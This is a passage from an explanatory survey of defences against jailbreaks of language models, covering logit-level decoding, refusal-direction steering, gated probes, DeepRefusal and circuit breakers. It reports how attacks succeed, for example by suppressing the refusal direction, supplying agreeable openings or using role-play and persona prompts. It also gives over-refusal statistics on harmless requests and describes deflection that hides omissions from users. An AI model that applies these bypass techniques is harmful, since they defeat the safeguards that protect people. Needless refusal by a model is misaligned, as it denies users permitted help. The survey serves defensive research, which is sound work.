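| Vicuna | 10 | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% |
| Vicuna | 40 | 65.8% | 65.2% | 14.6% |

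SafeDecoding prevented almost no harmful answers once the opening had gone wrong, whereas the new method prevented most of them. The new method also made a larger Llama 2 model, with 13 billion weights, about 29% faster, but the model's maths score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, probably because TinyLlama is bad at maths.

With SafeDecoding, Llama 2's false refusal rate on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% in Wang and colleagues' test, but Llama 3's rose from 5.2% to 49.6% in a later test. The later test found little change in Gemma 2 and Qwen3, so the side effects seem to depend heavily on how well SafeDecoding's two models work together. *SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, instead compares two small models, one of them trained for safety, and uses the difference to guide a larger one.

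#### Going back and trying again

Changing logits throughout an answer can badly damage its quality. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, showed this with contrastive decoding, which subtracts one model's logits from another's:

new logits = normal model's logits − α × unsafe model's logits.

The unsafe model here was an uncensored version of Qwen2.5. Raising α from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score for answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost 0. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* makes a similar criticism of other methods of this kind.

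CARE therefore intervenes only after a guard model has found a problem. It holds back the latest 40 tokens while the guard checks the answer. If the guard flags the answer, CARE deletes those tokens and generates replacements, up to five times. When CARE used contrastive decoding only for these rewrites, harmful answers fell to 4.57% and the overall quality score was 49.63.

Another kind of rewrite did slightly better without changing the logits. The model wrote a short criticism of what it had just said and then continued its answer, which gave 4.53% harmful answers and a quality score of 55.95. Deleting the text and trying again without any correction left 10.06% of answers harmful, so the form of the correction mattered too.

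A larger buffer made the model safer but slower to respond. Harmful answers fell to about 1% when users waited an average of about 120 tokens, compared with 57 in the main test. CARE still relies on a guard to detect harm, so it misses whatever the guard misses. Hu and colleagues also used a guard model to count the harmful answers, which may hide some of those errors. They tested only one model, on a collection of safety-related questions instead of jailbreaks.

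#### Tracking refusal in the logits

Logits can also provide a warning without a separate guard. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compare the logits of words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", with those of words that signal refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At each token t, they compute

margin(t) = average compliance logit − average refusal logit.

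A negative margin means refusal is ahead. Across 720 answers to harmful requests, covering four models and three kinds of attack, the margin usually turned negative early in the answer when a jailbreak failed, but it turned negative late or not at all when the jailbreak succeeded.

Park and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that stops the answer and sends a refusal if the margin hasn't become negative within the first five tokens. The rule uses only the opening, although the researchers tracked the whole answer. The average attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but attacks spread over several messages succeeded as often as before in all four models.

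The rule stopped none of the plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of the harmless requests that had the format of an attack. The rule therefore responds to the format of a prompt as well as to its content. An extra check on the margin before the first token reduced the 46.0% to 12.6%.

### Using logits to reduce over-refusal

The observation behind SafeDecoding also holds in reverse. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 a harmless question about killing a character in a video game. The model refused, beginning with "I", which had a probability of 60.8%, but "Sure" was still among the top five candidates, with 0.41%.

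Their method, AdaCD, runs the same model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt telling it to refuse. Subtracting the normal logits from the refusing ones and converting the result into probabilities shows which tokens the instruction favours. The software then either adds or subtracts these probabilities:

new(x) = r(x) ± 4.5 × d(x),

where r is the refusing version's probability and d is the probability computed from the difference. The software adds d if both versions have the same top token and the normal version is nearly as confident as the refusing one. Otherwise it subtracts d, which makes a refusal less likely.

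| Model | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, with AdaCD | Malicious requests refused, before | Malicious requests refused, with AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 32.6% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 41.2% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 | 14.8% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

AdaCD added only 2% to 5% to the average time per token. But the malicious requests were plain ones, which all three models already refused almost every time, so these results don't show how AdaCD handles jailbreaks. It may handle them badly, because a successful jailbreak makes the normal version comply while the refusing version may still refuse. AdaCD would treat that disagreement as over-refusal and make refusal less likely, even though disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right. Wang and colleagues instead treat disagreement between their two models as a sign of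 danger and make refusal more likely.

### Attackers who adapt or control the decoding

SafeDecoding, speculative safety-aware decoding, CARE, AdaCD and Park and colleagues' stopping rule were all tested against static attacks, which did not adapt to the defences. Xu and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to SafeDecoding and suggested choosing α and the number of altered tokens at random, but left this for later work. Park and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who manipulate the logits.

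Gu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their single trigger word. One used only the prompt, and it succeeded 32% of the time against Vicuna without the defence and 0% with it. Another used white-box access to Llama 2 and full knowledge of the defence, and it failed on all 20 requests. The same prompts also failed on three other models, but the researchers had not optimised them for those models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attack that works 14% of the time would fail on all 20 requests in about one test out of twenty.

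All of these defences also assume that the defender controls decoding, the step in which software chooses each token. This is reasonable for a company that runs a closed model on its own servers and returns only text. But someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the defence out, and some companies have let customers adjust logits through their programming interfaces.

Training a model to refuse more persistently doesn't fully solve this problem. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strategic Deflection* that someone who can change the score of every token can suppress refusals wherever they appear. They propose training the model to give a harmless answer on a related topic instead of refusing. For example, if a user asked how to steal from a museum, the model would describe how museums protect their collections.

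Rachidy and colleagues built 3,400 training examples from 100 harmful requests and 34 agreeable openings, such as "Sure, here is a breakdown". Each example contains a safe answer and a harmful answer that start with the same opening. The main part of the training loss is

−log σ(β × [log π(safe answer) − log π(harmful answer)]),

where π is the model's probability for an answer, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because both answers share an opening, its probability cancels out:

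log π(safe answer) − log π(harmful answer) = log π(safe rest) − log π(harmful rest),

where each "rest" is conditional on the request and the opening. This part of the training therefore can't succeed by changing the first few words, as ordinary refusal training can. A second part of the loss makes the whole safe answer more likely, to keep the writing fluent.

In tests on Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 7 billion weights, the method made an attack on the logits much less successful and largely preserved performance on harmless requests. The attack was designed to defeat refusals, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker expected deflection. An attacker can suppress the fairly small set of phrases that refusals use, but a deflected answer would be harder to block in this way because it uses the ordinary vocabulary of its topic. The owner of an open-weight model could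 still retrain it to remove the behaviour. Deflection could also confuse an honest user whose request the model had misjudged, because the model would appear to comply without telling the user that it had left something out.

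## The refusal direction and defences that steer hidden states

A model computes its logits from its hidden states, so the hidden states must already contain whatever makes "Sorry" more likely than "Sure". In 2024, researchers found that much of this lies along a single direction. A defence can push the hidden states along this direction while the model runs, without using a second model or changing the weights.

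### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, gave open chat models a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, averaged each set and subtracted:

r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts.

This gives one candidate direction per layer. They kept the candidate that affected refusals most in a separate set of prompts.

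A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose the harmless prompts average (1, 1) and the harmful ones (4, 5). Then r = (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's position along this direction is

score = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number.

The harmless average scores 1.4 and the harmful average 6.4. Suppose the model refuses every prompt that scores above the midpoint, 3.9. If a jailbreak moves a harmful request to (3, 2), it scores 3.4, so the model answers.

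Real models have no such exact threshold, but their refusals depend heavily on the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues added it to the hidden states, models refused harmless instructions. Gemma, for example, declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Suppressing the direction removed most refusals of harmful requests in models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

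These two results make refusal look like a switch, since adding one quantity causes a refusal and removing it prevents one. They don't show what the quantity represents. Arditi and colleagues wrote that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something people can't easily interpret.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that when a model refuses a harmless question, it often does not represent the question as harmful, which suggests that the refusal direction does not stand for harm. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes the turn markers.

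The informative cases were harmful instructions that the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so an answered harmful instruction lay closer to other harmful instructions than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same instruction lay closer to the harmless ones that the model answered. A model's hidden states can therefore represent a question as harmless even when the model refuses it. The refusal seems to form at the turn markers, which would explain why Any-Depth Alignment can prompt a new decision by inserting them again.

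Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar value, 0.16, in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

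The cake example is ambiguous because "No" is itself a kind of refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely however the model judged the request. The request to make a bomb is a clearer example. Adding the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. The refusal direction therefore appears to control the form of the reply more than the model's judgement of the request.

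Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction stays much the same. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. A detector could catch these jailbreaks by reading the harm signal directly.

### Several directions, and what jailbreaks share

The switch also turned out to have more than one part. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

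r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. The cones had up to five dimensions.

Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that could each be changed without altering the others' effects, and found several. A single direction computed as a difference of averages can therefore control refusal without capturing everything that produces it. Suppressing that direction also lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Using the optimised directions instead reduced that loss by 40% on average.

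Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared a model's hidden states for the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. They averaged the difference over 282 pairs to get one "jailbreak vector" for each type of attack. The vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, even though the attacks ranged from role-play to strings of gibberish.

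A vector from one type of jailbreak could also block other types. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a vector from the hidden states, often one from a different type of attack. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, this lowered the average success rate from 100% to below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The test used only 20 successful examples of each attack, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

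In most of the models, one effect the successful jailbreaks shared was to weaken the harm signal, making a request look less harmful at the end of the instruction. When Ball and colleagues removed the harm component from the vectors and repeated the test, jailbreaks succeeded 30% to 48% of the time in three of the four models, so the vectors had lost much of their effect. In the fourth model, MPT, jailbreaks still succeeded only 6.6% of the time. How much the harm signal dropped also didn't predict which jailbreaks worked best.

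This result agrees only partly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal high. The two teams used different models and attacks, and both found that results varied a lot between attacks. The safest reading is that a jailbreak can succeed by hiding the harm, blocking the refusal, or both. A defence that corrects only one of these should miss some attacks.

### Steering as a defence

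The basic steering defence adds the refusal direction to the hidden state:

new h = h + a × r,

where a sets the strength. With r scaled to a length of 1, the score rises by exactly a. In the two-number example, a = 1 moves the jailbroken request from (3, 2) to (3.6, 2.8). Its score goes from 3.4 to 4.4, above the threshold of 3.9, and the model refuses.

The same shift applies to harmless prompts, so one that scored 3.2 would now score 4.2, and the model would refuse it too. A small value of a lets some jailbreaks through, while a large one causes over-refusal and eventually damages the text. When Ball and colleagues subtracted their jailbreak vectors from every hidden state, a Qwen model lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Llama models lost up to 5 points and the other models up to 2.8.

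Ball and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, and most defences of this kind act there. In early layers, hidden states mostly reflect the wording and format of a prompt, and by the last layers the next word is largely determined. The developer also has to decide whether to steer every prompt or add a gate, a rule that applies the shift only when something suggests a jailbreak.

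#### The same shift for every prompt

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shifts hidden states without a gate. It uses the direction along which the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts vary most, which should be close to the difference between the two sets' averages when the sets are far apart. It keeps only the 5% of the direction's entries with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Shifting only this 5% made the model about as safe as shifting the whole hidden state. At high strengths, shifting the whole state sharply reduced the quality of ordinary answers, while shifting 5% did much less damage.

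The tests covered nine models and ten jailbreak methods. Steering raised the share of attacks stopped from 61.4% to 100% in the largest Llama 3 model and from 62.7% to 93.9% in the largest Qwen2 model. Gains in the smaller models varied widely. The share rose from 55.3% to 95.5% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 63.1% to 78.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge found the steered models' ordinary answers about as good as the originals. In the results table, the rows for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen1.5 7B are identical in nearly every column, which looks like a copying error.

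As with SafeDecoding, tests on ordinary instructions are a weak check for over-refusal. In a later comparison by another team, described below, Jailbreak Antidote raised over-refusal on pseudo-harmful prompts by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Shen and colleagues' main experiments don't include an attack designed specifically to defeat the defence.

#### A shift that depends on the prompt

A fixed strength is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. *SafeInt* replaces it with a shift that the software learns to compute from the hidden state. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, write the update as

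new h = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh).

Here Uh is the hidden state's position along a few learned directions, and Wh + b is the position it should have instead. The formula replaces Uh with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. If the two are already equal, the hidden state doesn't change, so in principle the method needs no separate gate.

SafeInt applies the update at layer 12 and learns U, W and b from jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests. Training aims to make the hidden states of jailbreaks in later layers resemble those of plain harmful requests, which the model would normally refuse. It also aims to keep the hidden states of plain harmful requests and harmless ones unchanged. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 5.21 to 4.09 without this second aim, but only to 5.09 with it.

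The training jailbreaks all came from one method, which adds gibberish to a request, but the defence also worked on five others. Across the six methods, it cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 67% to under 3%, compared with about 7% for SafeDecoding. On Llama 2, the rate fell from about 13% to zero. These results are consistent with Ball and colleagues' finding that different jailbreaks shift hidden states in similar ways.

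Wu and colleagues also ran two automated attacks that optimised their prompts against the defended Vicuna model. Neither attack succeeded on any of 50 AdvBench requests. On 50 requests from another collection, one attack never succeeded and the other succeeded 6% of the time. This is better evidence than a static test, but the samples were small, and both attacks were existing methods that weren't built to exploit the learned shift. Wu and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary tasks but not over-refusal.

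#### A gate in front of the shift

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, use a probe as an explicit gate. The probe scores the prompt once. If the score is high enough, the software adds the refusal direction for the whole answer. Otherwise, it leaves the model alone.

Their main model was Falcon-Mamba, which carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running summary. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token can instead draw directly on all the earlier ones. Refusal works in much the same way in both designs. A direction computed in Llama 3.1, a transformer, still controlled refusals in Falcon-Mamba after a rotation aligned the two models' hidden states.

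The table shows attack success on Falcon-Mamba for three families of jailbreak, each tested with 200 harmful prompts. The last column shows refusals of harmless XSTest questions. CAST (conditional activation steering) is an earlier gated method.

| Defence | Prefix injection | Role-play | Fictional framing | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 62.0% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 29.0% |
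| CAST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Refusal direction, no gate | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Refusal direction with gate | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

With the gate, prefix injection had an average success rate of 3.3% over three runs. The gate made no difference to attack success, but it prevented almost all the over-refusal the shift would otherwise have caused.

CAST's 100% figures are misleading because only about a tenth of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judge counted the incoherent ones as compliance. The incoherence apparently came from where CAST reads its direction. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state it received. Bosco and Srinivasan compute the direction from the updates alone, while CAST uses the accumulated hidden state. In a controlled comparison, the direction from the updates worked about equally well wherever they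 added it. The direction from the accumulated hidden state ruined Falcon-Mamba's output at the same strength, though it could work within a narrow range of lower strengths.

The gate also reduced the success rate of prefix injection in four other models. The rate fell from 98% to 14% in Mistral but only from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6, another model that isn't a transformer. The gate didn't improve Mistral's resistance to role-play.

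The 12% figure understates over-refusal because the probe was trained on the same kind of XSTest question. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the gated model refused 46.3% of the harmless prompts. A simpler defence, which sends a stock refusal whenever the same probe fires, refused 47.5% of them and stopped attacks equally well. Bosco and Srinivasan say that steering adds no protection of its own here. The same comparison applies to any gated method, since a gate that reliably recognises jailbreaks could simply block them.

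In another test, an attacker tuned prompts against the defence. The probe still flagged all 100 prompts on Falcon-Mamba, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the defence. But the same attack weakened the probe in a transformer, so the result doesn't carry over to most models people use.

#### Steering without a fixed direction

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, published in November 2026, do without a refusal direction. Their method monitors attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. If a token spreads its attention over K earlier tokens in shares p₁ to p_K, the normalised entropy is

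H = −(1 / log K) Σ p_i log p_i.

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. TERM measures H while the model reads the end of the prompt and again while it writes its response. If attention becomes more spread out than it was during the prompt and stays that way, a control value C rises from 0 towards 1.

The software then rescales the update that one layer adds to the most recent hidden states:

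new h = h + ω × update, with ω = 1 − βC, never below −1.

For example, with β = 2, C = 0.25 gives ω = 0.5, which halves the update, while C = 0.75 gives ω = −0.5, which halves the update and reverses its sign. The method therefore changes only the size and sign of an update the model has already computed.

Dang and colleagues compared TERM with earlier defences on seven known attacks. The earlier defences included Jailbreak Antidote, CAST and AdaSteer, which adjusts how strongly it steers for each prompt. Each cell gives the share of attacks stopped, followed by the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions refused.

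| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% / 5.6% | 41.4% / 5.0% | 30.3% / 13.7% |
| CAST | 63.4% / 5.0% | 42.0% / 4.4% | 34.1% / 18.1% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6% / 8.6% | 69.6% / 6.8% | 41.6% / 16.7% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 2.1% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 85.9% / 7.2% |
| TERM | 97.0% / 1.4% | 98.4% / 0.6% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

The two methods that adapt their strength to the prompt did far better than the others. Jailbreak Antidote stopped about the same share of attacks on Llama 3.1 as in its designers' tests, but only 41.6% on Gemma 2, compared with 78.1% in the designers' tests. The attacks differed between the two tests, so a steering defence's average is a poor guide to its performance against attacks other than those tested.

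TERM refused fewer harmless questions than the undefended models, which is unusual for a defence. Its selectivity depends on the comparison with the prompt and on the gradual build-up of C. Without either one, TERM still stopped about 94% of the attacks on Llama 3.1, but it refused around 80% of the harmless questions. When Dang and colleagues kept ω from going below zero, TERM stopped only 41.7% of attacks, barely more than the undefended model.

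It is less clear why reversing part of what one layer does should lead to a refusal. Dang and colleagues computed a refusal direction afterwards and found that TERM had moved harmful prompts towards it and harmless ones away from it, but this describes the effect without explaining it. The benefit also varied within the Qwen3 family, where the share of attacks stopped rose from 44.6% to 87.0% in the 1.7-billion-weight model but only from 66.7% to 68.4% in the 8-billion-weight version.

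TERM runs at about 94% of the original model's speed. But all seven attacks used to test it were static, and Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and attacks spread over several messages to future work. An attacker who knew the method could look for jailbreaks that don't make attention more diffuse.

### Training refusal to survive without the direction

Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out steering, as well as logit-level defences, and can also suppress the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which is designed to make the model itself less dependent on that direction.

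During fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the hidden states at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the model had to rely on other features to refuse. In some examples, the answer also began with 20 to 25 harmful tokens, as in the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed against shallow alignment. The training set had 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations, and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench to limit over-refusal.

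The table gives attack success rates before and after the training. In the first test, the attacker has white-box access and suppresses a refusal direction computed from the model under attack. In the second, the attacker disguises requests as programming tasks, which the training didn't cover.

| Model | Direction suppressed | Programming disguise | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% → 0.2% | 87.1% → 0.2% | 86.8% → 0.4% |
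| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% → 36.9% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 30.1% → 0.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | – | 86.5% → 73.5% | 95.8% → 0.2% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data left Llama 3 at 83.5% in the first test, so the improvement came from the random removal. The results also suggest that the switch comes from how developers usually train refusal and isn't a fixed feature of language models. But the results varied between models. Llama 2 still complied with more than a third of requests when the attacker suppressed its direction, and Mistral still had almost no protection against the programming disguise.

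Llama 3 refused 20.0% of harmless requests when training never removed the refusal direction, 28.5% when it did so half the time and 49.5% when it always did. Xie and colleagues chose to remove it half the time. These figures may understate over-refusal, since the test prompts came from the same two collections as the prompts used to limit it. Llama 3 kept its general knowledge, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. The method isn't meant to stop someone from fine-tuning the model again to remove its refusals.

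### Ordinary system prompts

All of these defences depend on where a prompt's hidden state lies to begin with, and that depends on more than the user's request. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues kept the jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used five personality descriptions, such as a conscientious one, that had nothing to do with safety. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of them.

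Across seven open models and three jailbreak attacks, at least one personality raised the attack success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations. With the smallest Llama 2 model, one attack succeeded 2% of the time without a system prompt and 58% of the time when the model was instructed to be conscientious. A personality could also lower the success rate, which fell from 54% to 2% for another attack on Llama 3.1, but no personality was safer in general.

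Role prompts that people share online also changed how often the attack succeeded. In a larger Llama 2 model, where the attack had succeeded 14% of the time, telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

Park and colleagues then trained a probe on this model's hidden states just before it answered, to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They treat the probe's direction as related to refusal, although they fitted it to jailbreak outcomes rather than to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Each system prompt's average position along this direction correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate, but across only six points (five personalities and the case without a system prompt). The correlation was 0.61 for 15 role prompts not used to train the probe.

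Park and colleagues don't claim that the shift causes the change in attack success. If it does, the shift is a problem for steering with a fixed strength. Suppose that a system prompt lowers every score in the two-number example by 1.5. The jailbroken request then scores 1.9 instead of 3.4, and adding a = 1 brings it only to 2.9, well below the threshold. A developer who chose the strength without a system prompt would overestimate the protection. A method that adapts to each prompt might compensate, but it would need testing under several system prompts.

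### Whether the direction inherits the bias of its prompts

A difference of averages contains every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including those unrelated to harm. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and their harmless ones from Alpaca. Wu and colleagues used collections of this kind too, as did Bosco and Srinivasan. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench is full of phrases that signal bad intent. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, so the two sets differ in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness.

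Suppose the first number in the two-number example measures danger and the second measures alarming wording. The harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives more weight to wording than to danger. "How do I kill a Python process?" might be at (1, 5), which scores 4.6, so the model refuses. A politely worded request for something dangerous, at (4, 1), scores only 3.2, so the model answers it.

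Using prompts matched for wording would avoid this error. If the harmful prompts averaged (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, 3), the direction would be (1, 0) and the midpoint would be 2.5. The Python question would score 1 and the dangerous request 4, so both would fall on the correct side of the midpoint. This fix assumes that the developer can choose what refusal depends on. If the model itself refuses because of alarming words, a direction that accurately predicts its refusals will reproduce the error.

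Several results suggest that these directions pick up surface features of prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe fired on 78% of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak format until they added such prompts to its training data. Park and colleagues warn that their direction may partly reflect the style of the system prompts they used to find it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained how prompts scored along the harm direction, so a prompt's score might depend on whether it ends in a question mark or a full stop.

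There is also evidence that hidden states contain more than surface cues. Bosco and Srinivasan tested probes on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matching length and sentence structure. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe that used only surface features ranked them correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while a probe on the hidden states did so 99% of the time. The pairs came from handwritten templates, which probably made the task easier. When the researchers held out the hardest category of XSTest during training, the hidden-state probe's score dropped to 78%.

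But those results concern the probe. Bosco and Srinivasan used AdvBench and Alpaca to compute the direction they add to the hidden states, so it may still carry the bias that the matched pairs were meant to remove. Ball and colleagues came closer to avoiding this bias by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words. Adding the resulting direction still made models refuse harmless questions, so a direction can affect refusal even when it is computed from questions with similar vocabulary.

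A direct test would compare a direction from matched pairs with one from the usual collections, on harmful requests without alarming words and on harmless requests that contain them. None of these teams ran this test in its main experiments, so low over-refusal on XSTest is only indirect evidence that a steering defence responds to harm, especially when its gate has learned from XSTest itself.

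## Circuit breakers: retraining the hidden states behind harmful answers

A developer can retrain a model so that its weights produce different hidden states, rather than steering those states while the model runs. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, named after the switch that cuts off an electrical current when it becomes dangerous. It is meant to stop a model from finishing a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has got it to start one.

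### The argument for circuit breakers

Attackers can make the same harmful request in endless ways, so training a model against known attacks will always leave others uncovered. Harmful answers vary much less. Whatever prompt leads a model to write instructions for a bomb, the model has to represent the content of those instructions while it writes them. Zou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the hidden states behind a harmful output are independent of the attack that obtained it. An attack also has to keep the model on course through the many steps of an answer. Disrupting these hidden states should therefore block even attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the developer would only need to specify which kinds of output to prevent.

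The argument for circuit breakers depends mostly on the claim that the hidden states behind harmful answers don't depend on the attack. If the same harmful text can produce different hidden states in different contexts, some attacks will get past the defence. Disrupting these states will also spoil harmless answers if harmless text on the same subject shares them. Later tests showed signs of both problems.

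### How the training works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers. Zou and colleagues generated these with an uncensored model and removed any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, which they used for testing. The retain set contains text the model should keep processing as before. It consists of ordinary conversations, the XSTest questions and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

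The training needs the hidden states of a harmful answer, but a harmful request to a model that already refuses well produces those of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore also trained on harmful answers without the requests that had led to them. In Llama 3, this lowered the average attack success rate over six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%.

The software runs each text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy in training, and compares their hidden states at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden states, with negative values replaced by zero:

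rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)).

Suppose the original model's hidden state for a harmful passage is (3, 4).

| New hidden state | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Training begins in the top row, because the two copies are still identical. It pushes the new hidden state away from the old one until they are at right angles. Without the cut-off at zero, training would keep pushing it towards the exact opposite, (−3, −4). The loss depends only on direction, so (8, −6) also has a loss of zero, although it is twice as long as (4, −3).

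For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the old and new hidden states:

retain loss = ‖h_old − h_new‖.

If a harmless hidden state moves from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the retain loss is 1. The total loss combines the two, with weights that change during training:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss,

where t is the current step, T is the number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the rerouting loss therefore falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. If the harmful hidden state is at (5, 0) and the harmless one has moved by 1, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 1 = 7 at the halfway point. At the end, it would be 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 = 8, and most of it would come from the harmless text. Training thus starts by breaking up the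 harmful hidden states and pays more attention to preserving the harmless ones as it goes on. The whole process took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of a harmful answer. Either a refusal or nonsense would satisfy it, and a model with circuit breakers often produces meaningless or repeated words. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the harmful hidden states towards random targets. In Llama 3, two versions failed to train properly, and a third had an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. They suggested a refusal direction as another possible target but left it for later work.

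### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the retrained models on HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and the average covers all ten of their tests.

| Test | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Requests translated into other languages | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prompts that another model keeps rewriting | 18.7% | 7.5% |
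| Optimised gibberish | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Agreeable opening supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| White-box attack on the input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| White-box attack on the refusal direction | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The average includes the plain requests, which aren't attacks. Without them, the average fell from 40.9% to 4.1%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

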